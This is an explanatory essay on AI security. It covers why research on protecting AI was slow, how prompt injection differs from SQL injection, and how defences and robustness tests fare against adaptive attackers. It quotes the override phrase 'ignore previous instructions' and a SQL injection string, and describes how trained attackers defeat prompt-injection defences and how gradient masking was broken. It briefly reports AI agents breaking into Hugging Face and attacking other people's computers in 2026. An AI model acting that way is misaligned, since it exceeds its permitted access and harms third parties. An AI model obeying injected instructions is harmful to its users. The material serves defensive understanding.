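*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a security company's report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts 569 entries for AI-related flaws in 2022 and 2,130 in 2025. But about half of its total for 2018 to 2025 concerns graphics chips and other hardware, including the software that runs them. Among the entries with a recorded type of flaw, the most common type is cross-site scripting, an old problem with websites.

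| What people counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| CVE entries about a machine learning model (Musser and colleagues) | 1 by September 2022 | No later count by the same method |
| CVE entries on adversarial attacks (Maugeri) | No separate figure for 2022 | About 670 over 2021–2025 |
| All AI-related CVE entries (Girnus and colleagues) | 569 in 2022 | 2,130 in 2025 |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 15 in September 2022 | 33 in September 2025, then 57 |

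In 2022, a person could therefore have cited a count of one to show that AI flaws were rare, or 569 to show that they were common. Even a perfect count of flaws would not show how often attackers use them. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* examines more than 1,250 AI-related entries and reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2 percent of them, or about 50. Attackers don't exploit most ordinary flaws either, so this low share doesn't mean that AI flaws are unusually harmless.

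The CVE list may also be the wrong place to look for attacks on models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that malicious prompts, poisoned training data and leaks from models don't fit the list's definition of a vulnerability. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in this argument. If the people who run the list agree, the number of entries for models could stay near zero however many attacks succeed.

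If officials ignored security because attacks looked hypothetical, their attention should rise after serious incidents. It should rise more slowly where firms keep incidents secret.

### Bias, jobs and competitiveness came first

Politicians and regulators can deal with only a few problems at a time, and much of the early policy debate on AI was about discrimination. Musser and colleagues list guidance on discrimination from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. New York's financial regulator warned insurers about discriminatory algorithms. Government guidance on AI security, by contrast, was vague and contained little about specific risks or countermeasures.

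Companies made similar choices. Many software firms run bug bounties, in which they pay outsiders who report security flaws. When companies tried bounties for AI, they mostly asked for examples of unfairness, as Twitter did in a 2021 competition to find bias in one of its algorithms.

One likely reason is that regulators already had laws against discrimination to enforce. Loan applicants who think an algorithm unfairly rejected them can also complain, but if an attacker might later steal someone's data from a model, that person has no harm to report yet.

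All this is good evidence about regulators but weaker evidence about research, because an FTC lawyer's work on discrimination takes no money from a scientist who studies data poisoning. Research on bias can also help research on security, and vice versa. Several workshop participants thought AI vulnerabilities were in some ways more like bias than like ordinary software flaws, because bad data and poor design choices can cause both bias and vulnerabilities.

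The evidence that jobs and competitiveness crowded out security is even weaker. Governments sometimes cite economic growth as a reason to pursue security, as Britain did when it renamed its AI institute. The institute's decision not to focus on bias would fit the idea that bias and security compete for attention, but a change in political mood could have increased interest in security and reduced interest in bias without any competition between them.

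### No AI research funder owned the problem

In May 2022, Andrew Moore, then a vice president at Google Cloud, told the US Senate Armed Services Committee that defending AI systems against attack was "absolutely the place where the battle's being fought at the moment". The hearing was about the use of AI in cyber operations, so his warning went to senators who oversee the armed forces and were not responsible for setting priorities for university research on AI.

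Officials who fund AI research may assume that security is the responsibility of the defence ministry or the intelligence agencies, while officials who fund cyber security may assume that models are the responsibility of the AI programme. The pattern of funding supports this explanation fairly well. Defence and intelligence agencies helped to pay for the main American and Canadian work on defending models, and the Paris Peace Forum found that public programmes for cyber security research rarely cover AI.

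Regulators were also slow to take responsibility. A 2019 executive order told American agencies to document any authority they might have over AI. Many declined to respond or gave very superficial answers, according to Musser and colleagues.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. The 2019 White House workshop suggests that at least some science officials saw a shared problem, and civilian researchers could use the tools from the Pentagon's programme. The explanation is also hard to disprove, because defence and intelligence agencies keep some of their research secret. If they spent heavily on protecting AI systems, security would have been at the edge of the public debate without being neglected.

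If divided responsibility is the main obstacle, research money should appear where one programme brings both fields together. Canada's jointly funded projects and Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which has partners from both fields, fit this prediction. However, a government may set up a joint programme because it already cares about AI security. Divided responsibility is probably the best documented of the seven explanations, at least as an account of where public research money went.

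### Other people bear much of the loss

A firm that sells an AI office assistant might reasonably refuse to pay for a defence that would benefit society. Suppose attacks on the assistant cause an expected loss of £10 million a year, such as from a 10 percent chance of a £100 million loss. The firm bears £1 million of this through refunds and lost sales. Its customers and the people whose contracts and bank details the attackers steal bear the other £9 million. A defence would cost £2 million and halve the expected loss.

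| | Loss avoided | Cost of the defence | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | £5m | £2m | Gain of £3m |
| The firm | £0.5m | £2m | Loss of £1.5m |

The firm will buy a defence only if its share of the avoided loss is greater than the cost. This means *s* × *D* > *C*, where *s* is the fraction of the loss the firm bears, *D* is the loss prevented and *C* is the cost of the defence. In this example *s* has to be more than 2/5, or 40 percent, but the firm bears only 10 percent. If a law made the firm responsible for half of the loss, it would save a net £0.5 million by buying the defence.

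The problem is worse for research, because other firms can often copy the results. Suppose the £2 million is the cost of inventing the defence, and ten similar firms could then use it for free. Together they would save £5 million, more than the research costs. But each firm would save only £0.5 million, so each would prefer to wait for another to pay. This is an argument for public funding even when the industry would benefit overall from doing the research itself.

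American law partly supports the assumption that firms bear a small share. The United States has no general cyber security law that places clear duties on most companies. People who sue over poor security face contracts that disclaim responsibility and rules that often prevent negligence claims over purely financial losses. According to Musser and colleagues, almost no case ends in a clear ruling on who is liable. However, the FTC has acted against many companies for failing to protect consumers' data, so firms do bear some share. Musser and colleagues say only that industry "may" underinvest.

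DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) used company websites and business records to identify 66 firms active in the UK that protect AI systems. Only 14 specialised in this work, and half of those had 16 or fewer UK staff. The 14 specialists had an estimated 277 employees in total, compared with about 67,300 in the whole British cyber security industry. Of the 268 firms reviewed worldwide, 147 used AI for cyber security and 108 clearly offered to protect AI itself.

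Investors had put £82 million into the AI security specialists and £828 million into 15 specialists in ordinary software security. This ten to one ratio overstates the gap, because about £400 million of the larger sum went to a single company, Snyk, and £68 million of the smaller sum came after the start of 2022. Without Snyk, the software security companies raised roughly £70 million a year from 2019 to 2024, while the AI security companies raised about £23 million a year from 2022 to 2024. That ratio of about three to one is reasonable for such a new industry.

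Investment in these firms is small, as one would expect if their potential customers bore little of the loss from attacks. But the study measures suppliers, and a large AI company may employ its own security researchers instead of buying from a specialist. Many potential customers also had little AI to protect in 2024. For the earlier DSIT review, consultants invited 17 organisations to an interview and spoke to seven, only one of which had deployed its own AI system. None of the client organisations had yet focused on the security of its models.

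The same explanation also applies to ordinary software. When criminals break into a company's database, the customers whose details they steal bear much of the loss, and the same weak liability rules apply. The explanation might show why firms spend too little on both kinds of security, but it can't account for the difference between them unless AI firms bear an even smaller share of the loss.

If this explanation is right, organisations exposed to the loss should try to pass it back to their suppliers. The interviews support this with a single case. A large international bank, the only interviewed organisation that had deployed AI, planned to put minimum security standards into its contracts so that it could take legal action after a breach.

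### Firms have reasons not to look

A company that finds a serious flaw in its model may be worse off than one that never looked, because it may be unable to remove the flaw at a reasonable cost and the press may treat a flaw in an AI system as a bigger story than one in a printer driver. Several participants in the 2022 workshop thought this attention gave companies a strong reason to stay silent, and that some might prefer not to find out about vulnerabilities. Musser and colleagues add that many cyber security teams lack the machine learning expertise to recognise an attack on a model, so a company could also miss one by accident.

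These are impressions, and it is hard to see how anyone could count flaws that nobody looked for. Some later evidence supports these impressions. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reports that AI companies differ a lot in whether and how they acknowledge flaws specific to AI. It also cites a case in which even major companies responded slowly when researchers told them about a flaw in language software.

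Some companies do look for flaws in their products. The DSIT review lists attacks by teams at Microsoft, Kaspersky and Palo Alto Networks on their own companies' products, and the results are public. All three sell security products, however, so they gain more than most companies from showing that they can find flaws.

Official counts of AI vulnerabilities depend heavily on whether someone is looking for them. Girnus and colleagues count 194 AI-related CVE entries in 2020 and 539 in 2021, and they attribute the jump to Google's systematic security audits of TensorFlow, its free library for building models. The increase came from Google checking its own code, not from a near-tripling of attacker activity.

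If other companies looked less carefully, the low counts of 2022 were partly a result of their reluctance. Musser and colleagues suspected this and called MITRE's 15 case studies a severe undercount of actual attacks. An official could have taken the counts as evidence that attacks were rare when firms were keeping quiet about them. The two explanations can both be right, and the available counts can't separate them.

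### AI and cyber security people talk past each other

Practitioners describe a gap between the two professions, partly because they use the same terms differently. When an AI safety researcher mentions AI security, they may mean keeping a very capable system under human control, or preventing a foreign state from stealing the model weights. A company's head of cyber security may take the same phrase to mean that staff shouldn't paste customer records into a chatbot. Their job covers ransomware, data protection law and the next audit, but not AI escaping from human control.

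Distrust of claims about AI also helps keep security at the edge of national debates on AI research. Security companies have advertised products as AI for more than a decade, and customers found that many of them did very little. People who bought these products may have learned to ignore claims about what AI can do, including warnings about its dangers. Security and AI researchers also tend to go to different conferences and read different publications, so a good argument in one field can take years to reach the other.

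Most of this evidence comes from personal accounts, sometimes given by people who earn a living training one group in the other's subject, but some comes from documents. Musser and colleagues note that cyber security experts distinguish between patching a flaw, remediating it and mitigating it. For example, a firm whose AI office assistant obeys strangers' emails could remediate the flaw by switching the assistant off for good, or mitigate it by having a person approve every attachment. Machine learning engineers generally don't make these distinctions, so they may call a flaw "fixed" when a security expert would not.

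The British market study gives a rough measure of how separate the two industries were. The government's lists contained about 2,200 cyber security firms and 3,700 AI firms, but DSIT found only 144 firms on both. Some of these used AI to detect intruders but did not protect AI itself.

The two fields had held joint workshops, but a few such meetings probably do little to connect people who work in different companies and answer to different managers. If this separation matters, cyber security staff should adopt AI as a tool sooner than they study how to protect it, because the tool helps with a job they already have. More firms offer AI for cyber security than security for AI, which fits this prediction, but customer demand for better tools could also explain it.

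### Attention rose before the incidents of 2026

Britain began working on AI security well before the alarming incidents involving AI agents in 2026, so those incidents can't have caused its early efforts. It published a review of cyber security risks to AI in May 2024, announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research that November, and renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

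Demonstrations by researchers are a better candidate explanation. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, language models were part of products that millions of people used. In 2023 researchers showed that text on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat extract personal information from its user. Another demonstration used a malicious website to take over a ChatGPT session and steal the conversation. DSIT included both in its review, published six months before the government announced the laboratory. Officials may have taken the problem seriously, even without a real crime, because they could picture it happening to a product on their own computers.

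The incentives of researchers and AI firms could have kept research on AI security small for years, but they can't explain why governments became more interested, because those incentives had changed little by 2024. Researchers still wanted high benchmark scores, and no general change in liability had made AI firms pay for most of the damage from attacks.

The institute's new name is weaker evidence than the laboratory, because ministers were mostly thinking of misuse and threats to the country. The name shows that "security" had become a more attractive word in British politics by February 2025, but it doesn't show what happened to research on protecting AI systems.

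The incidents of 2026 may well have increased spending. But after a summer in which AI agents attacked other people's computers, British ministers mainly funded protection against AI rather than research on protecting AI systems from attackers.

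## How does a flaw in an AI model differ from a flaw in ordinary software?

A programmer who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually remove it by rewriting the faulty code. The developers of an AI model can rarely do this, because there is no faulty line of code to rewrite. They can make an attack less likely to work, but so far they can't rule it out.

Musser and colleagues list four differences between flaws in AI and flaws in ordinary software: where the flaws come from, whether developers can remove them, how much they vary between versions, and how hard it is to agree on what counts as a flaw. Arguably the most important difference for language models is that they have no boundary between instructions and data, but Musser and colleagues mention this only in an endnote.

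### Flaws that come from training

An AI model's flaws depend partly on its training data, so two models built with the same code can have different flaws. An engineer can't find these flaws by reading the code, and testing finds only some of them. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, or word fragments. That allows roughly 10^102 different 20-token messages, far more than anyone could test.

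Neither an ordinary program nor a language model can be tested on every possible input, but engineers can read the program's code and reason about whole groups of inputs at once. If the code rejects every password longer than 64 characters, they don't need to try each long password to know it will be rejected. Nobody can yet read a language model's weights in this way, so testing a model on 10,000 messages shows how it handled those messages but gives only indirect evidence about how it will handle the next one.

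### Patching, remediation and mitigation

Patching changes the software to remove a flaw. Remediation covers both patching and taking the whole system out of use. Mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes attacks rarer or less harmful.

"Patching" an AI model usually means retraining it, and the term is a poor fit. Musser and colleagues point out that retraining can be too expensive and can introduce new flaws. Researchers have also shown that some formal definitions of a successful AI patch don't guarantee that the flaw is gone. Musser and colleagues therefore expect developers to rely more on mitigation and to keep more systems running with known flaws.

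Retraining can also damage the model. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to train a model to prefer the one that obeys the user over the one that obeys an instruction planted in a document. A version of Llama 3.3 trained this way answered 84.5 percent of the questions in a broad academic test correctly, the same as the original. But when the prompt included five worked examples, the original scored 82.8 percent and the retrained version 28.4 percent. On school mathematics problems with one worked example, the score fell from 93.7 percent to 2 percent.

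Shilov and colleagues suspect that SecAlign trained the model to behave in ways that suit only the format of its training examples. They are promoting a rival defence, but they have published their code, so others can check the figures. A developer who tested the retrained model only on plain questions would have concluded that the extra security had not worsened its performance.

### Flaws that vary between versions

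A warning about ordinary software can list the affected versions, because each version either contains the faulty code or doesn't. The affected versions of an AI model are harder to list. Some firms keep training a model on new data, so it changes every few days, and others adjust copies of one model separately on many devices. Musser and colleagues warn that an attack or a defence may work on some of these versions and not on others.

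A defence can look much better than it is when it is tested only with attacks developed against the undefended model. Shilov and colleagues trained an attacking language model to write prompt injections against the original Llama 3.3, rewarding it whenever one worked. It succeeded in 99 percent of the test cases against the original but in only 4 percent against a version retrained with SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection. A tester could easily have reported that SecAlign had fixed the problem. But a new attacker trained against the SecAlign version succeeded in 82 percent of cases, which shows that the retraining had mainly made the old attacks obsolete.

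### When are sunglasses an attack?

Musser and colleagues use the example of sunglasses to show how hard it is to separate worrying attacks from neutral, or even expected, behaviour by users. Sunglasses make it harder for a face recognition system to recognise the wearer. Most people wear them only to protect their eyes, but someone who wants to avoid recognition can wear the same pair.

If a vulnerability is defined as something that allows a violation of a security policy, whether a model's error counts as one depends on what the system is for. If a face recognition lock fails to recognise an employee in sunglasses, the door stays shut and nobody has broken the policy that only staff may enter. If a casino uses the same model to spot people it has banned, the same error is a vulnerability, because a banned gambler can get in by wearing sunglasses.

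The CVE list of known flaws generally leaves it to a product's owner to decide what the policy is. An AI product can have several owners. For example, one company may train a general model, another may adapt it to a particular job, and a third may hold the patent on the training algorithm. They may disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw and who should deal with it. Makers of ordinary software have similar arguments about components they buy from suppliers.

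### SQL injection and prompt injection

Many websites store their records in a database and retrieve them with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by typing in a surname. When a customer types Smith, the shop's program puts the name into a command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The database returns every order under that surname. The quotation marks show it where the surname begins and ends, which gives an attacker an opening. A visitor could type `Smith' OR '1'='1` into the box, and the command would become:

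`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith' OR '1'='1'`

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the surname early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every order, and the shop shows the visitor every customer's orders. This is SQL injection, in which a database treats data as a command.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The program first sends the command with a gap where the surname should go, and the database interprets the command. After that, the program sends what the visitor typed, and the database compares it with the surnames on file. If the visitor types quotation marks and SQL words, the database searches for them as a surname and finds no match, so the programmer doesn't need to predict what attackers will type.

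Prompt injection looks like the same problem. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text to the CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model follows this text, it has treated data as a command, just as the database did.

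David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, nevertheless considers the comparison dangerous, because it encourages developers to look for an equivalent of the parameterised query. No equivalent inside the model is known. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model processes them all in the same way to predict the next token. It has no separate step that fixes the meaning of the instruction before processing the CV.

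Developers usually label the parts of a model's input with markers that show whether the text came from the developer, the user or an outside document. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful but says they don't create a hard security boundary. The model has only learned in training to give the labels some weight, so other features of the text can outweigh them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify who is speaking more by how the text sounds than by its label. In ordinary software, a parameterised query treats the user's input as data regardless of how it is worded.

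David C suggests a different comparison, with what security experts call a confused deputy, a program with special permissions that someone without those permissions can trick into using them. An AI office assistant with access to a firm's files is such a program. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging instead, mostly through limits outside the model. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

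The article predicts that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, but does not prove it. It also says that parameterised queries "mitigate" SQL injection, although they are a patch under the definitions above, which shows that even security experts don't always distinguish the two terms.

### Why a filter is not a patch

Many developers add a filter, a program that checks incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. The simplest filters block known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against relying on them because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. A filter trained on many examples will probably catch more, but it will still make mistakes.

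If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts, the chance that it stops all 100 of an attacker's attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Attempts | Filter stops 99% | Filter stops 99.9% |
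|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Making the filter ten times better isn't a patch, because the attacker can send about ten times as many emails at almost no cost. A parameterised query is a patch because it makes *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, zero for this kind of attack, so even a million attempts would fail.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning each has a 1 percent chance of success regardless of the others' results. If an attacker keeps sending the same email to a filter that always classifies it the same way, 100 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one, and the 63 percent figure is much too high.

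A sensible attacker changes the email after each failure, so the 63 percent is probably too low. For example, if the chance of success starts at 1 percent and rises by one percentage point after every failure, the attacker has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, compared with 18 percent if the chance stayed at 1 percent.

Experiments show how much learning can help an attacker. Shilov and colleagues first tried a fixed set of prompt injections on GPT-OSS-20B, an openly published model from OpenAI, and none worked. An attacker trained against the model succeeded in 95 percent of cases. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's commercial models, the success rate rose from 0 to 36 percent. Neither model was protected by a separate filter, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by security researchers from several universities and companies, reports that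 filters that look for instructions hidden in data have also failed against attackers who adapt.

Defenders can learn from an attacker's failures too. David C recommends keeping detailed logs, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early ones may show up as failed actions. Logs could catch a stranger who sends one email after another, but they won't catch an intelligence service that practises on a stolen copy of the model on its own computers.

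### Can researchers build the missing boundary?

Several groups have tried to give language models something like a parameterised query. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes an early attempt, StruQ, which puts instructions and data into separate channels and trains a model to follow only the instructions. A firm that rents access to another company's model usually can't use this method, because it requires retraining the model and changing how programs send text to it.

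A language model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, and it normally uses the same list whether the token comes from an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes this step for tokens in documents by rotating each pair of numbers in the list by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The model can then learn, through ordinary training, to treat the two kinds of token differently. An attacker can't fake the rotation through the wording of an email, because the system applies it according to where the text came from.

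ASIDE reduced successful attacks but did not eliminate them. The average success rate across the models tested fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one set of attacks and from 45 to 36 percent on another. Zverev and colleagues limited their claims to single exchanges, where instructions and data are clearly distinct. When Shilov and colleagues later tried ASIDE in AI agents, it rarely produced usable commands for the agents' tools, and it completed only 10 percent of the tasks in one test. Three members of Shilov's team had also worked on ASIDE, so they had little reason to understate its performance.

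ASIDE's partial success suggests that labelling the data is not enough. Zverev and colleagues found that, from the first step, a simple classifier could use the model's internal numbers to tell instructions from data with 100 percent accuracy. Even so, the model sometimes followed instructions in the data. With a parameterised query, the database has no step at which it could execute a value such as a surname as a command.

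Shilov and colleagues' own defence, Heads of Security, adjusts a model's attention, the process that sets how much each earlier token influences what the model does next. A model has many attention heads, each of which does this separately. Training sets how far each head reduces the influence of untrusted text. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and a planted instruction. If the defence multiplies the planted instruction's share by 0.1 and rescales the total to 100 percent, that share falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Other heads can still process the document normally, so the model can still summarise it.

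Heads of Security produced the best results of these attempts. The strongest trained attacker succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B in 97 percent of cases without a defence, 85 percent with SecAlign and 10 percent with Heads of Security, and the model kept nearly all of its ordinary ability. Attackers who could see the model's weights still reached a 50 percent success rate, using about three times as much computing as they needed against the undefended model. The 10 percent figure may also be too low, because attackers trained directly against the new defence succeeded too rarely to learn much, and a better training method might produce a stronger attacker.

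Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can guarantee complete protection in models of the usual design. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, someone who sees only the model's internal numbers for a piece of text and has to guess which kind of source it came from will be wrong with probability at least ½(1 − *TV*). *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same internal numbers equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same ones. If *TV* is 0.9, even the best possible guesser is wrong 5 percent of the time. Pant and colleagues argue that *TV* is always below 1 because instructions and documents use many of the same words. They add that training can cover only a finite number of phrasings, while attackers can always invent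 more.

The argument is weaker than the word "impossible" in the paper suggests. It shows that training can't guarantee safety, but not that a successful attack exists against every model. Pant and colleagues also assume, without proving it, that trusted and untrusted text still overlap in the model's later stages. They name ASIDE as a design that their proof doesn't cover, but attacks on ASIDE still succeed, so a model isn't necessarily secure just because the proof doesn't apply to it.

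Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave problems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in data, as when it reads a web page to learn how to use a new service. A model that ignored all such instructions would be safer but much less useful. An attacker can also do harm without giving any instructions, for example by putting false bank details on an invoice. A parameterised query wouldn't stop that either, because the database would still store the false details.

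### Ordinary software has stubborn flaws too

Many of these difficulties also arise in cyber security. System administrators often leave flawed systems online because patching them is hard or slow. A manufacturer can't rewrite the circuits of chips it has already sold. Owners of ordinary software also disagree about whether an odd behaviour is a bug.

Separating instructions from data was slow and imperfect in ordinary software too. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for, so some of it ends up where the computer will run it as code. Pant and colleagues estimate that it took about three decades of layered defences to contain these attacks. One defence was a hardware feature that lets a computer mark parts of its memory as data it must never run. Attackers responded by stringing together pieces of code already in the program. SQL injection has a clean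 fix and was first described in the 1990s, but according to David C it peaked only around 2010, because few websites had protected themselves.

Experts disagree about how new the problem is. Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they did not see flaws in modern AI models as different in kind from other vulnerabilities, and participants in their workshop thought existing security processes could handle many of them. In *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, an article for an American association of computing researchers, Mackoul (2026) says that securing AI agents is in many ways "fundamentally different" from earlier cyber security. But most of the article's reasons, such as unpredictable behaviour and uncertainty about who is accountable for failures, also apply to some extent to large systems of ordinary software.

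Musser and colleagues list four differences, three of which are mostly differences of degree. Flaws in AI models are harder to predict, vary more between versions and are harder to define, but ordinary software has these problems too. The fourth difference, patching, is one of kind. Programmers can often make ordinary software follow a rule for every possible input, as they do with a parameterised query. Nobody knows how to make a language model do this, whether by retraining it or by labelling its data. If someone finds a way, patching will also become a difference of degree.

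Cyber security has long experience with people, whom nobody can patch. Employees fall for fraudulent emails, so firms limit the damage by restricting what each employee can do alone. In this respect a language model is more like a gullible employee than a faulty database. But employees differ from one another, whereas thousands of firms may use the same model, so an attacker who finds a message that fools it can try that message on all of them.

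## How do cyber security researchers test whether an AI system withstands attack?

Cyber security researchers test an AI system by attacking it themselves. They assume that a real attacker will know how the defence works and keep changing the attack until it succeeds, so they do the same. Machine learning researchers more often count how many items in a fixed test set a model handles correctly. A defence can score over 95 percent on a fixed set and still let through nine out of ten attacks from someone who has studied it.

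### Average score and worst case

Suppose a firm wants to test the filter that protects its AI office assistant from prompt injection. It collects 1,000 malicious emails, 50 in each of 20 styles. The filter blocks every email in 19 of the styles, but only 5 of the 50 emails in Welsh. That makes 955 blocked emails out of 1,000, so the firm reports a score of 95.5 percent.

An attacker who knows about the weakness writes only in Welsh, and 90 percent of the emails get through. If *w* is the share of emails in a style and *s* is the attacker's success rate in that style, the overall success rate is:

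*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*s*₂₀

In the firm's test, every *w* is 1/20, and every *s* is 0 except the one for Welsh, which is 0.9. The sum is 0.9/20, or 4.5 percent. A real attacker chooses the shares, *w*, and can set the one for Welsh to 1. That raises the sum to 90 percent, and retries would raise it further.

The firm could also raise its score without making the assistant any safer. If it added 30 more styles that the filter always blocks to the test, the score would rise to 98.2 percent, but the Welsh emails would get through as often as before. If nobody had thought to test Welsh, the score would have been 100 percent.

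Fixed test sets go out of date too. CyBOK, a guide to what cyber security professionals need to know, points out that attackers respond immediately to a new detection system, so the system soon faces data unlike its test data. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain that many researchers test language model defences with collections of prompts that worked against an earlier model.

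Random testing is also bad at finding rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a failure, so the system would almost certainly look perfect. An attacker may find a failure much sooner because they don't pick inputs at random.

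For image classifiers, researchers can write the worst case as a formula. Take an image *x* with the correct label *y*, and let the attacker change it into any image *x*′ that differs from *x* by no more than a limit *ε*. If *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model *f* is, the worst-case loss for that image is:

max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*), over every *x*′ within *ε* of *x*

The tester then averages this over many images. An ordinary accuracy test leaves out the "max" and uses each image as it is, which takes only a few hundred or a few thousand samples. Testers usually can't calculate the maximum exactly because there are far too many possible altered images, so they search for bad ones and report the worst they find. A tester who searches badly makes the defence look stronger than it is.

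### The steps of a sound test

The tester first decides what counts as a successful attack. In malware detection, for example, an attacker gains a lot if the detector labels a malicious program as harmless but may gain nothing if it labels a harmless program as malicious. For the office assistant, success might mean that a confidential contract reaches an outside address.

Next, the tester decides what the attacker knows. The usual rule is Kerckhoffs's principle, which comes from cryptography and dates from 1883. It holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about how it works except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this to AI and say that a defender may keep a small secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a secret list of phrases that an email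 filter blocks probably doesn't, because an attacker can send test emails and see which ones the assistant acts on.

The attacker's access also matters. An attacker might have a full copy of the model, send it inputs and see how confident it is in each answer, or see only the final answers. A defence that withstands someone with a full copy should also withstand someone who sees only answers, but the reverse doesn't follow. If a test finds that attackers with less access do better, the tester has probably made a mistake.

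Researchers disagree about how much computing power testers should allow the attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that testers shouldn't limit it artificially. If an attack takes ten seconds against one defence and one second against another, the first defence is no more robust. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence isn't secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of graphics chips can overcome it in a day.

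*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that cost matters much more, because real attackers choose the cheapest method that works and any attack can succeed with enough resources. A test can satisfy both sides by reporting the worst result and what it cost to achieve. A bank might not care about an attack that costs £1 million and steals £1,000, but it would want to know if the cost fell to £100.

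Few researchers usefully report how much money or work an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at 1,549 papers from four leading cyber security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Most measured the number of queries to the model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit. The third-place team needed 608 but submitted first, so its attack may well have taken less working time.

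Once the defence is complete, the tester tries to break it with an attack adapted to that defence. If the developers then change the defence, the tester has to start again. Carlini and colleagues warn that running existing attacks with their standard settings isn't enough, because those settings were tuned against older defences. They also say that an attack has to stay within the limits the developers stated. A large sticker on a road sign doesn't disprove a claim about tiny changes to an image, although it may show that the claim has little practical value.

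Finally, the tester should report the result of the best attack on each input, not each attack's average across all inputs. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 30. Each attack alone leaves the classifier with 70 percent accuracy, but an attacker can use whichever works on a given image, so the true accuracy is at most 40 percent.

### Most published defences failed

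In 2018, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed that their defences worked even against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences depended on the same flaw, and the team broke six of them completely and one partly.

The flaw concerned gradients, which show how steeply a model's loss rises or falls as each weight or pixel changes. Developers use gradients to adjust the model's weights in training. An attacker can instead calculate the gradient for an image's pixels and change each pixel in whatever direction raises the loss. The seven defences made this gradient useless to the attacker, but the altered images that fooled the model still existed.

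For instance, suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of ten before the model receives the image. A very small change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the model's answer, so the calculated slope is zero and the attack program can't use it to choose how to change the image. Athalye and colleagues got past steps like this by calculating the slopes as if the step left the image unchanged. These slopes were slightly wrong but accurate enough to find images that fooled the model.

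| Defence | Accuracy in the original paper's test | Accuracy after the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming the image, such as by rebuilding it from pieces of clean images | Over 60% | 0% |
| Encoding each pixel as a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| "Purifying" the image with a second model | 46% | 9% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 32.8% | 0% |

The designers of the random resizing defence had dismissed testing it against a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the defended system's accuracy to zero.

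The two defences without the flaw both used adversarial training, in which developers train a model on altered images until it classifies them correctly. The better of the two classified only 47 percent of images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel's brightness by up to about 3 percent of its range, though this was the best result on that set of images.

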